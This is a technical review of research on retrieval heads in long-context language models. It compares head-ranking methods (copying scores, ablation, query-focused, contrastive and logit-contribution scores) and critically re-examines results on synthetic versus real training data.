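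A more sensitive measure, the drop in the answer's log-probability, avoids this ceiling. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five models a record with a website's name and IP address and asked for either the name or the address. They zeroed each head and measured the drop for the answer's first token, without using attention weights. They selected heads in two ways. In the first, they took the top 50, tested them by activation patching, and kept 20 that mattered more for this task than for control questions. In the second, they started from the top 30 and cumulatively removed up to ten, each time choosing the head whose removal did the most additional harm.

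The two selections shared only three to five heads but did equal damage when removed. Both started from the same ablation ranking, so some overlap was expected. If the 20 heads were a random choice from the top 50, a set of ten from the top 30 would contain four of them on average. Given the shared ranking, the two procedures therefore agreed about as much as they would by chance. Several sets of heads may be equally good answers. If two methods based on ablation can differ this much, a difference between a copying list and an ablation list doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

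Rankings based on attention also differ from one another. Bayram's main detector measured how often a head's largest weight fell anywhere on the needle as the model began to answer. A stricter detector supplied the right answer and measured attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. In OLMo-2-7B, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, and each detector's list shared about 64% of its heads with the other (a Jaccard overlap of 47%), against 8% or 9% expected by chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lists shared about 36% of their heads (a Jaccard overlap of 22%). Bayram gives no rank correlation for Qwen because 86% of its heads tied at zero.

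The choice of detector affected the result of an ablation in Mistral-7B. Bayram zeroed the dimensions that carry long-range position information in half of the detected heads, and did the same to other heads in the same layers as a control. With the stricter detector, recall fell to zero, while recall in the control stayed at 1.00. With the main detector, the effect was only about 0.2, and recall in the control fell to 0.585, apparently because the main detector had left important heads in the control group.

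Random error in the scores is probably not the main reason for such disagreements. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, computed copying scores for Hunyuan-A13B, a large model from Tencent, at six points in its long-context training. After the first 20 billion tokens, successive lists of the top 30 heads had 28 or 29 heads in common, and the rank correlations were between 0.88 and 0.92. At least in this model, a fixed copying score gives a repeatable ranking, though the ranking changes if attending to the needle is defined differently.

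*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads by how much attention the words of a question put on its answer. Masking the top 16 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's score on a set of long-context tests from 82.5 to 54.4. The median score was 79.3 when masking each of 23 random sets of 16 heads from the same layers, so the ranking did find important heads. But the mean for the random sets was only about 75.5, which implies that masking a few of them did far more damage than masking the rest. Those few sets may have included critical heads that the attention ranking missed and that ablating heads one at a time might have caught.

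Ma and colleagues also report that, across all 1,024 heads, their ranking's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with a measure of how much each head behaves like an induction head. In Mistral-7B the correlation was 0.45. Since induction resembles a dictionary lookup, attention rankings and key-value rankings should agree to some extent. How much they agree in Llama-3.1-8B is unclear, because the only printed key-value ranking for that model seems to come from a smaller one.

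### Heads that copy one token and not the next

An average over 600 tests can hide large variation between them. Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in their long-input Llama 2 copied at least one token of the needle in every context, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used random identifiers as needles and recorded which heads were copying at each token.

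In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at any one step, with a standard deviation of nearly 8, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. Lin and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was 0.28 between the heads active at one step and those active at the next, and 0.35 between the heads active at a step and the 20 with the highest average scores. They conclude that a fixed list captures only a fraction of the retrieval.

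The second figure makes the fixed list look worse than it is, because the index for a set of 13 and a set of 20 can't exceed 0.65, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. An index of 0.35 means roughly 8.6 shared heads, so about two thirds of the heads copying at a typical step were in the fixed top 20. The same rough calculation gives 63% to 73% for the other four models.

Lin and colleagues also masked the active heads at each step. This took two passes through the model per token, one to find which heads were copying and one to write the token without them. Masking the active heads reduced needle accuracy much more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison favors the first method, because it uses knowledge of what each head is doing at that step and removes more heads when more are active. Even so, the result shows that heads with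 modest average scores can be important for particular tokens. When Lin and colleagues masked five or more active heads, between 4.5 and 7 of the fixed top 20 began copying in their place, but accuracy still fell.

They repeated the analysis on HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from different passages. Because the answer may not be copied word for word from the passages, they scored each head by the share of its attention on the supporting facts. Masking the heads active at each step again hurt performance the most.

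Tracking heads step by step gave little practical advantage in most models. Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of a HotpotQA text the model could see. Llama-3.1-8B gave 45.6% exact answers with heads predicted afresh at each step, 39.8% with a fixed list, and 27.2% with random heads. In Llama-3.2-3B the fixed list did better, at 42.8% against 38.4%, and in the other three models the two methods were within two points of each other. Someone who needs one list of heads to keep therefore loses less accuracy by using the average ranking than the token-by-token results suggest.

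### Training a model to prefer its unmasked answers

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use needle rankings to improve models instead of explaining them. In their method, RetMask, the intact model writes a response $y_w$ to an ordinary user request, and a copy with its retrieval heads zeroed writes another, $y_l$. They then train the model to prefer the first by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

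$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta (r_w - r_l)}\right)$$

Here $r_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of $y_w$ under the model in training and its probability under the original model. $r_l$ is the same quantity for $y_l$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the intact model's response becomes more likely relative to the masked model's. As a control, Ma and Okazaki made the rejected responses by masking the same number of heads from outside the retrieval set.

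They tested the results on *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark that combines synthetic recall with six kinds of more realistic long-context task, including summarization, citing sources and ranking passages by relevance. The table gives average scores over inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, or up to 64,000 for the Olmo models.

| Model | Before training | Change with retrieval heads masked | Change with other heads masked |
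|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 35.5 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 42.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The retrieval heads gave the better average in every model, but on Qwen3 at 128,000 tokens, another control that masked heads entirely at random scored slightly higher than RetMask (45.9 against 45.6). Ma and Okazaki corrected the Olmo figures after finding an error in their earlier experiments on those models.

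For Llama at 128,000 tokens, most of the advantage came from passage ranking, where the score rose from 13.7 to 18.2 with RetMask and fell to 11.4 with the control. The citation score rose from 3.1 to 5.3 with RetMask and to 3.5 with the control. Summarization improved by more than five points with RetMask but even more with the control, so that gain presumably came from preference training in general. Synthetic recall was already at 95.1 and barely changed. Heads selected for literal copying thus helped improve tasks that require much more than copying.

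This is only indirect evidence of transfer, because nobody removed the heads during the HELMET tasks. The ranking affected the scores through the training examples. A response from a model without its retrieval heads may omit details from the request, but it may also have other flaws, and the training discourages them all. The control masks the same number of heads but isn't matched for how much this damages the responses. If masking retrieval heads does more damage, the contrast may simply be easier to learn from. Training on better and worse responses from the same intact model lowered Llama's average at 128,000 tokens, so a difference in quality alone isn't enough. After training, Llama's copying scores rose by an average of 0.051 for the masked heads and 0.001 for the others, which suggests that the training affected those heads in particular.

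Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the copying, as in Llama, because the other heads can't make up for the masked ones. Four models are limited evidence for this, and Ma and Okazaki exclude Olmo-3-Think from the direct comparison because its written reasoning changes how the score works. The control results also fit the explanation poorly. Olmo-3-Instruct spreads copying over more heads than Llama does, but its advantage over the control was 2.4 points, twice Llama's 1.2.

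### Needle scores as predictors of other scores

*HELMET* compared dozens of whole models in 2024 and concluded that needle tests and similar synthetic tasks were poor predictors of performance on realistic ones. An easy test can't separate models that have all nearly mastered it. A model can also score almost perfectly on an easy test and do badly on a harder one, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did with 95.1 on synthetic recall and 3.1 on citation.

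Liang and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling while training one model. They trained Hunyuan-A13B on 200 billion tokens to extend its inputs from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its needle score was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% after 50 billion, but its perplexity on the needle's answer kept falling until about 150 billion. At each of the six checkpoints, they briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model and ran it on three other long-context benchmarks. The table gives the correlation of each early measure with the later scores.

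| Measure before fine-tuning | RULER questions | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle score | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Needle perplexity (lower is better) | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.63 |
| Average copying score of the initial retrieval heads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Liang and colleagues prefer perplexity to the needle score because its correlations are stronger. With six checkpoints, the difference between 0.86 and 0.91 is far too small to distinguish from chance, and none of the correlations with LongBio is statistically significant. Any two measures that improve steadily during training will correlate, even if they have no common cause. The benchmarks are also not very natural, since MRCR uses artificial conversations and LongBio uses made-up biographies. The RULER questions come closest to an ordinary task because they draw on real paragraphs.

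These high correlations are compatible with *HELMET*, because checkpoints of one model differ mainly in how much training they have had, while separate models differ in size, data and fine-tuning, any of which can improve one ability without the other. Neither kind of correlation shows whether the two tasks depend on the same heads. A model could be good at both finding needles and summarizing by using different heads for each. A test that every model passes could still identify heads that matter on other tasks, because copying scores continue to vary after accuracy has reached 100%.

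## Retrieval heads from synthetic and real training data compared

A head ranking from a needle test or a dictionary lookup is useful for real tasks only if the test and the tasks depend on mostly the same heads. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) fine-tuned the same model separately on real and synthetic versions of three tasks, then recorded which heads copied information in each resulting model. The sets of heads overlapped far more than expected by chance, but the models trained on synthetic data usually did worse on the real tasks than those trained on real data, and much worse on one task.

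### Three tasks, made steadily less realistic

MDQA is the multi-document question answering task that Liu and colleagues built from real Google queries. The model reads a set of Wikipedia passages, only one of which answers the question. For a question about the name of Don Quixote's horse, one of the other passages is about a sculpture of him riding it.

*MuSiQue* (2021) links simple questions into longer ones, so that each step needs the answer to the previous one. In SummHay Citation, the model receives a statement and must list the numbers of the documents that support it. These documents come from *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) and are themselves synthetic, so the task is "real" only in a relative sense.

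Zhao and colleagues made each task less realistic in two ways. They simplified the facts the model had to find, by replacing real names with random four-character strings or, in SummHay, by shortening the sentences. They also replaced varied surrounding text with repeated filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." They combined these changes in different ways to make four synthetic versions of each task, and added a fifth version that was purely symbolic.

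The symbolic version of MDQA is a key-value test from *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024). The model reads dozens of small numerical dictionaries and reports the value of one key. The symbolic version of MuSiQue chains lookups together. To find "the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ", the model must look up ERQG in dictionary KVTJ to get FQDR, look up UDPB in dictionary FQDR to get BPUG, then look up TZAM in dictionary BPUG. In the symbolic version of SummHay, the model must name the two lists that contain a given random string.

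In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, in the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and left the original weights unchanged. Inputs were about 32,000 tokens long. On MDQA, Llama reached an F1 score of 0.83 after training on real data, but only 0.49 after training on the best synthetic version. The gaps were much smaller on MuSiQue (0.45 against 0.41) and SummHay (0.81 against 0.79).

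More realistic data wasn't reliably better. On MDQA, the versions with random names gave 0.47 and 0.49, while those with real names gave 0.31 and 0.41. Perhaps the model has to use the text when the names are random, because it can't answer from memory. The symbolic dictionary gave 0.48, nearly the best synthetic result.

Xiong and colleagues had earlier found that training on dictionaries improved MDQA performance more than training on MDQA itself. Their inputs had only about 4,000 tokens, and they used fewer training examples. Both studies are evidence that some skill transfers from dictionaries to real questions, but neither shows whether the two tasks use the same heads.

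### How a large set gets high recall

Zhao and colleagues identified retrieval heads using the copying score from needle tests. They used real examples to score the model trained on real data, and for each model trained on synthetic data they used synthetic examples of the same kind. They included every head that scored above zero, a low threshold that a head could meet by copying one token anywhere in the 40 or 140 test examples.

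The copying score doesn't suit SummHay, where the answer is only a document number, so a head instead got credit for picking out any token in the sentences that supported the statement. Zhao and colleagues call these heads *insight heads*.

They then measured how much of the real set each synthetic set recovered:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|H_{\text{real}} \cap H_{\text{synth}}|}{|H_{\text{real}}|}$$

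Recall has a weakness, because a set can recover many of the right heads just by containing a lot of heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads and the real task uses 20 of them:

| Synthetic set | Heads in the set | Real heads recovered | Recall | Recall expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 12 | 60% | 15% |
| B | 80 | 16 | 80% | 80% |

Set B has the higher recall but does no better than 80 heads chosen at random. This matters for Mistral because many synthetic versions of its training data produced far more scoring heads than the real data did.

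An early version of the paper describes Llama's synthetic sets for MuSiQue and MDQA as strict subsets of the real ones. But its recall figures for a second training run are ratios of set sizes, which measure overlap correctly only if the smaller set always lies inside the larger. For 118 heads from symbolic MuSiQue data and 135 from real data, it gives 0.87, which is 118/135. The conference version gives 0.75 for the same two sets, so about 101 of the 135 real heads were in both.

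That is still far above chance, since a random set of 118 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads would recover about 12% of the real set. The table gives the corrected recall and the F1 score on the real task for this second run, in which Zhao and colleagues put adapters in the MLPs as well as the attention heads.

| Training data | MDQA recall | MDQA F1 | MuSiQue recall | MuSiQue F1 | SummHay recall | SummHay F1 |
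|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Real, restricted range of questions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Natural facts, varied text | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Natural facts, repeated or filler text | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Simplified facts, varied text | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Simplified facts, repeated or filler text | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
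| Symbolic | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Most synthetic versions of the training data recovered between half and nine tenths of the heads found with real data. The overlap could be smaller when only the attention heads had adapters. In that run, symbolic MuSiQue data produced 74 scoring heads and real data produced 129, so the synthetic set could have recovered at most 57% of the real one. Zhao and colleagues report an overlap of at least 0.76 across the three tasks, but this must be the share of synthetic heads that also appear in the real set.

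The heads in both sets also tended to have higher copying scores. On MDQA, Llama's shared heads averaged about 0.05, against about 0.01 for the rest. Much of the disagreement therefore involves heads that rarely copied anything, so a stricter cutoff might have produced closer agreement.

### Whether overlap predicts performance

If the choice of heads explained how well synthetic training worked, the versions with higher recall should have scored better on the real task. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation. The last column below leaves out one model, for a reason explained after the table.

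| Task | Llama, attention only | Mistral, attention only | Llama, adapters throughout | Same, without the real-data model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| MuSiQue | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| SummHay | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The correlations of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.58 match the recall tables only if they include the model trained on the full real data. That model's recall is 1.00 by definition, because it is compared with itself, and it has one of the best scores on every task, so it supports the correlation regardless of the results from synthetic data. Without it, the MuSiQue correlation disappears. If the attention-only figures for Llama also include this model, removing it would lower 0.75 to about 0.6 and 0.22 to about −0.1.

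The perfect correlation on SummHay is harder to dismiss, because five synthetic versions would fall into the right order by chance only once in 120 times. But the correlation fell to 0.58 when the adapters covered the whole model, and a correlation that changes this much between two training runs is not a dependable predictor of performance.

The correlation on MDQA is weak partly because the synthetic scores were so close together. In the attention-only run, three of the five scores were between 0.47 and 0.49, so their order may be little more than noise. The narrow spread doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, though, because models trained on restricted sets of real questions scored much higher without sharing more heads. In the second run, the model trained only on "who", "when" and "where" questions recovered 77% of the real set of heads and scored 0.84, while the model trained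 on simplified facts in varied text recovered 82% and scored 0.49. The large advantage of real training data on MDQA therefore doesn't come from the model copying with a more suitable set of heads.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the sizes of the copying scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when no head has a nonzero score in both. Again, models with similar scores could perform very differently.

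### What the models had in common before training

According to the lay summary of *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, models trained on unrealistic data "developed very similar retrieval heads" to those trained on realistic data. Much of this similarity may predate the fine-tuning, because all the Llama models in the comparison started from the same weights. Fine-tuning with small adapters may have left the function of most heads unchanged, as further training did in the models that Wu and colleagues compared.

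*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that models had small sets of retrieval heads at the end of pretraining and kept all of them through further training. The average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7 in one group of models and from 5 to 6.3 in another.

The most informative baseline would be the original Llama-3-8B, scored on the same real examples before any fine-tuning. If its heads already recovered 75% of the real set, the overlap could not be attributed to the synthetic training. That result would support using a synthetic test to rank heads, since it would mean that the heads are a stable property of the model. It would be less useful for choosing training data, because nearly any data would appear to produce the right heads.

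### Heads differ between real tasks too

The similarity between tasks depended on what the model had to retrieve. For Llama, the copying scores on real MDQA and real MuSiQue, which both require a short answer from the text, had a cosine similarity of 0.84. MDQA and SummHay had a similarity of only 0.44 when Zhao and colleagues scored heads for copying the document number. The insight heads and the heads that copied the number had a similarity of only 0.08, although both contribute to the same citation.

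Each real task had a cosine similarity above 0.66 with its synthetic versions, except for the symbolic versions of MuSiQue and SummHay. The simple dictionary was therefore a reasonable match for MDQA, but the chained dictionaries were a poorer match for multi-step questions. This supports using key-value tests to find heads for simple questions about a text. However, a few high-scoring heads can dominate cosine similarity, so it is weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is in the same order.

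*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) cites Zhao and colleagues as evidence that heads found by copying generalize poorly across domains. The heads do differ between question answering and citation, but that claim is too broad, because the heads found on real and synthetic versions of a single task overlap.

### Masking heads and patching them between models

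Zhao and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring heads because overlap in attention doesn't show that a model needs the shared heads. They compared the effect with that of zeroing three random sets of the same size. Removing just the top ten heads sharply lowered performance on all three tasks. Removing ten random heads lowered F1 by less than 0.05 or not at all, except in Llama on MDQA, where F1 fell further.

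This is good evidence that the top heads are necessary. It would have been stronger if the random heads had come from the same layers as the top heads, because the copying heads are mostly in the last two thirds of the model. The test seems to have used heads ranked on the real tasks. If so, it shows that copying scores can identify necessary heads, but not that a synthetic ranking would have identified the same ones.

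In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the shared heads performed worse in the models trained on synthetic data. They ran the real-data model and a synthetic-data model on the same real question, then replaced the outputs of selected heads in the synthetic-data model with those of the same heads in the real-data model. On MDQA, patching 71 shared heads raised the F1 of the Llama trained on symbolic dictionaries from 0.48 to 0.73, while patching 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50. Patching the shared heads alone thus closed about three quarters of the gap to the real-data model.

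Zhao and colleagues conclude that synthetic training can reach the right heads without teaching the model to use them well. They suspect that the difference lies in earlier layers, which supply those heads with information. For instance, a head may be able to copy a name but attend to the wrong passage because the vectors it receives don't mark the right one clearly enough. Patching can't confirm this, because the real-data model has already found the answer by the time its head outputs are copied into the synthetic-data model. The experiment shows that the shared heads can pass a good answer to the rest of the model, but it doesn't show which part of the synthetic-data model failed to find one.

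The comparison with unshared heads is less informative than it looks. Zhao and colleagues define these as heads found only in the real-data model, but the group sizes in the second run match the number of heads found in only one of the two models, whichever it was. On symbolic MuSiQue, 34 heads were unique to the real set and 17 to the synthetic set, and the reported group size is their sum, 51. Including heads that the real-data model didn't use for copying may have weakened the comparison group.

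The patching result also did not hold when the adapters covered the whole model. Patching shared heads lowered the symbolic MDQA score from 0.46 to 0.33 and the symbolic MuSiQue score from 0.37 to 0.10. Across all the versions tested, patching unshared heads gave the best result in seven cases and patching shared heads in six. The patching experiments therefore only weakly support the claim that poor use of the shared heads explains the gap.

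The recall tables are stronger evidence that having the right heads isn't enough, because models with much the same heads had very different scores. This is a different question from whether a model can work with only a few heads, which engineers need to know before discarding the rest. Zhao and colleagues changed the training but left every head in place, so their results don't show how well a model would do with only the shared heads.

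The comparison by Zhao and colleagues also doesn't show whether an ablation ranking would transfer to real tasks. They selected heads by attention, in models already fine-tuned for each task, and used ablation only afterwards. The copying score misses gather heads on both synthetic and real data, so the two sets of heads could agree even if both omitted gather heads. The comparison also changes the training data and the test data together. Ablating each head of the original Llama-3-8B on both the dictionary task and MDQA would separate the effect of the test from the effect of training.

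Researchers still rely on synthetic data to detect retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki list this as a limitation of RetMask and suggest that detecting heads with real data could improve the method.

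## Rankings taken from realistic questions and from answers that are not copied

The copying score does not count cases where a head finds the right passage while the model reads the question, or where it attends to one word and helps the model write another. Four groups of researchers argue that copying tests therefore miss important heads, and each group proposes a different ranking.

All four change both the scoring rule and the data, so either change could explain an improvement. If the scoring rule is at fault, researchers can fix it and keep their synthetic data, but if the data are at fault, a test using a made-up dictionary may also identify the wrong heads, however carefully researchers score them.

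### Attention from the question to the evidence

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* ranks heads by how much attention the words of a question put on the passages that answer it. For a question $q$ with $|q|$ tokens and relevant passages $D^*$, the score of head $h$ is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} A_h(i,j)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. If the four tokens of a short question put 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 of a head's attention on the right passage, the head scores 0.3. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so it makes no difference whether the answer would be a copy.

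The researchers averaged this score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, or over 128 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. These small samples gave a fairly stable ranking. Three separate samples of 128 questions produced lists of 64 heads that shared 50 to 57 heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the query-focused ranking and the copying ranking share 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Chance would give overlaps of only 1 and 4, so the two methods seem to find many of the same heads but rank them differently. The paper, however, describes this as a substantial divergence.

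The researchers masked the top 32 heads from each list and ran a needle test. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely, while masking the copying heads did much less damage, even though the researchers had chosen the copying heads using needle tests and the query-focused heads using chat histories. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 query-focused heads also did more damage than masking 16 copying heads, but the gap was smaller with 32.

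A model can still answer wrongly when its heads find the evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to trace a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but the attention on it fell sharply.

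Ye and colleagues then made every head attend more to the tokens that these heads picked out. This improved results on several long-context benchmarks, with relative gains of up to 25%. They had chosen the heads using Natural Questions, so the ranking was useful on tasks quite unlike the one that produced it. This is evidence that the heads locate information well on many tasks, but it doesn't show that the model depends on them.

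### Telling the right passage from similar ones

A head can attend strongly to the right passage and even more strongly to a wrong one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score each head by comparing the two:

$$S_{\text{CoRe}}(h) = \frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/t}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the average attention from the question to the relevant passage, $s_i^-$ is the same quantity for irrelevant passage $i$, and the temperature $t$ controls how much small differences count. Suppose head A puts 0.30 of its attention on the right passage and 0.40 on a wrong one, while head B puts 0.20 on the right passage and 0.02 on the wrong one. The query-focused score ranks A higher. With $t = 0.1$, the contrastive score ranks B higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.27 for A.

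Tran and colleagues scored heads on 1,000 Natural Questions examples, each with one relevant passage and 49 that a search system had judged similar to the question. They kept the top eight, which they call CoRe heads, and used them to rerank 40 passages returned by a search system, ordering the passages by the attention from the question to each one.

The table gives reranking scores for Llama-3.1-8B on BEIR, a collection of search datasets, and on one of those datasets, Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant passages are nearer the top.

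| Heads used for reranking | BEIR average | Quora |
|---|---|---|
| *None (original search order)* | 49.1 | 86.7 |
| All heads | 50.2 | 78.7 |
| Top 8 by copying score | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Top 8 by query-focused score | 51.3 | 74.6 |
| Top 8 by contrastive score | 52.1 | 82.3 |

The copying heads came last on average, but only by 2.1 points. They beat the query-focused heads on Quora, where many wrong candidates look almost right.

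In Llama-3.1-8B, the CoRe and copying rankings have none of their top eight heads in common, but they share 16 of their top 32 and 30 of their top 64, far above the 1 and 4 expected by chance. In Mistral-7B, they share two of their top eight. Tran and colleagues consider the lower-ranked heads unimportant because reranking works best with fewer than ten heads, but an engineer who keeps 30 or 50 would get many of the same heads from either ranking.

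Both lists and the query-focused top eight omit L16H22 and L17H24, the gather and aggregate heads that Bick and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that the query-focused and contrastive scores count only attention from the words of the question, and neither head performs its function at those words.

Reranking is also a poor test of whether a model needs particular heads, because it uses the same attention weights that selected them. Tran and colleagues removed the second half of the model's layers and still got nearly the same reranking scores. A model without those layers probably couldn't write a sensible answer, so heads can be excellent for sorting passages whether or not the rest of the model uses them.

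### A needle test with a reasoning step

*Not All Heads Matter* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the needle test but makes the right sentence harder to find. In one example, the needle gives John's age as 12 and Mary's as 13, then describes each one's favorite activity. The question is about the younger one's favorite activity. The model has to work out that John is younger before it can retrieve the answer, but it can still copy the answer word for word.

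They also relaxed the scoring rule. If the right answer $c$ has $N$ tokens, the score takes the head's $N$ largest attention weights at each step of writing the answer and adds up those that fall anywhere in $c$:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\;\sum_{\substack{i \,\in\, \text{top } N \\ i \,\in\, c}} a_{t,i}$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the head's attention weight on token $i$ at step $t$. A head can now score above zero without attending to the exact token being written, so fewer heads are tied at zero.

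Fu and colleagues used the scores to decide how much memory each head gets for its keys and values. They start with an equal allowance for every head, move part of each allowance into a shared pool, and divide the pool among the heads in proportion to their scores. Suppose there are 1,024 heads, each with an initial allowance of 128 tokens, and half of each allowance goes into the pool. The pool then has room for 65,536 tokens, so a head with 1% of the total score ends up with room for $64 + 0.01 \times 65{,}536 \approx 719$ tokens, while a head that scores zero keeps 64.

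They tested this on six question-answering datasets from LongBench, with inputs averaging about 8,700 tokens. The table gives mean scores when heads store an average of 128 tokens each.

| How memory was divided | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *No limit* | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| Equally among heads | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| By copying score | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| By the new score on reasoning needles | 32.0 | 31.4 |

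The new ranking was better in both models, but the copying ranking gave 71% of the improvement over equal shares in Llama and 92% in Mistral. On LooGLE, whose questions depend on information spread across long documents, the new ranking scored 7.16 against 6.88 in Llama and 8.84 against 8.82 in Mistral. Fu and colleagues tried eight sizes for the shared pool and reported the best result, so the smallest of these differences could come from tuning.

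This kind of test disrupts the model less than ablation because every head stays in place. It measures which heads need access to distant tokens, so an important head that attends only to nearby text could safely receive very little memory.

### Questions that share no words with the needle

NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", is a needle test designed so that a model can't find the needle by looking for words from the question. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of the needle "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question of which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the needles also support questions with a second step. These might be about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

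NoLiMa is hard for small models, especially in long texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B answered 30.6% of questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text and 4.0% with 32,000. On QA-1, a more conventional question-answering task, the same model's accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

The needle contains the right answer, "Yuki", so the model can still copy the name once it has found the sentence. NoLiMa removes the wording shared by the question and the needle that would lead the model there. This is usually called "non-literal retrieval", but the term describes the search better than it describes the answer.

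*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* argues that the last step often isn't copying either. A head may attend to a landmark's name and make the model more likely to output "Yuki". This can happen if earlier heads have already added information about Yuki to the vector at the landmark's position, much as a gather head collects an answer letter at the end of a line. The copying score would not count the later head's contribution.

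### Scoring what a head adds toward the answer

The paper's method, LOCOS, starts with the contribution of a single position. A model calculates the logit of each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a learned vector for that token. Let $u_y$ be this vector for the right answer $y$. A head with attention weight $\alpha_j$ on position $j$, value vector $v_j$ and output projection $W_O$ adds $\alpha_j W_O v_j$ to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the answer's logit is

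$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

A head with an attention weight of 0.30 on the needle contributes nothing if its output is orthogonal to $u_y$. Another head might attend with a weight of 0.08 and contribute 1.3. LOCOS would rank the second head above the first, and an attention ranking would do the reverse.

The next step compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, the contrast is

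$$C = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to match the needle's length. In the paper's illustrative example, a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7, and all the other positions together contribute 58.3. The contrast is $4.7 - \frac{12}{2988} \times 58.3 \approx 4.5$. Without the subtraction, a head that promotes the same name wherever it attends could get a high score.

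A high contrast means that the contribution per token is much greater in the needle than elsewhere, but most of the head's effect can still come from the rest of the text. In the example, the rest of the text contributes twelve times as much in total as the needle.

Finally, LOCOS averages $C$ over all the answer tokens in the trials that the model got right. It needs one run of the model per trial to score all the heads, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each head.

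An attention-based score is a special case of this one. Suppose $u_y^\top W_O v_j$ has the same value $c$ at every position. Then

$$C = c\left(M_{\text{needle}} - \frac{n}{N-n}\,M_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

where $M_{\text{needle}}$ and $M_{\text{rest}}$ are the head's total attention on the needle and on everything else. Looking at the output can change the ranking of heads with the same attention pattern only if their outputs push toward the answer by different amounts.

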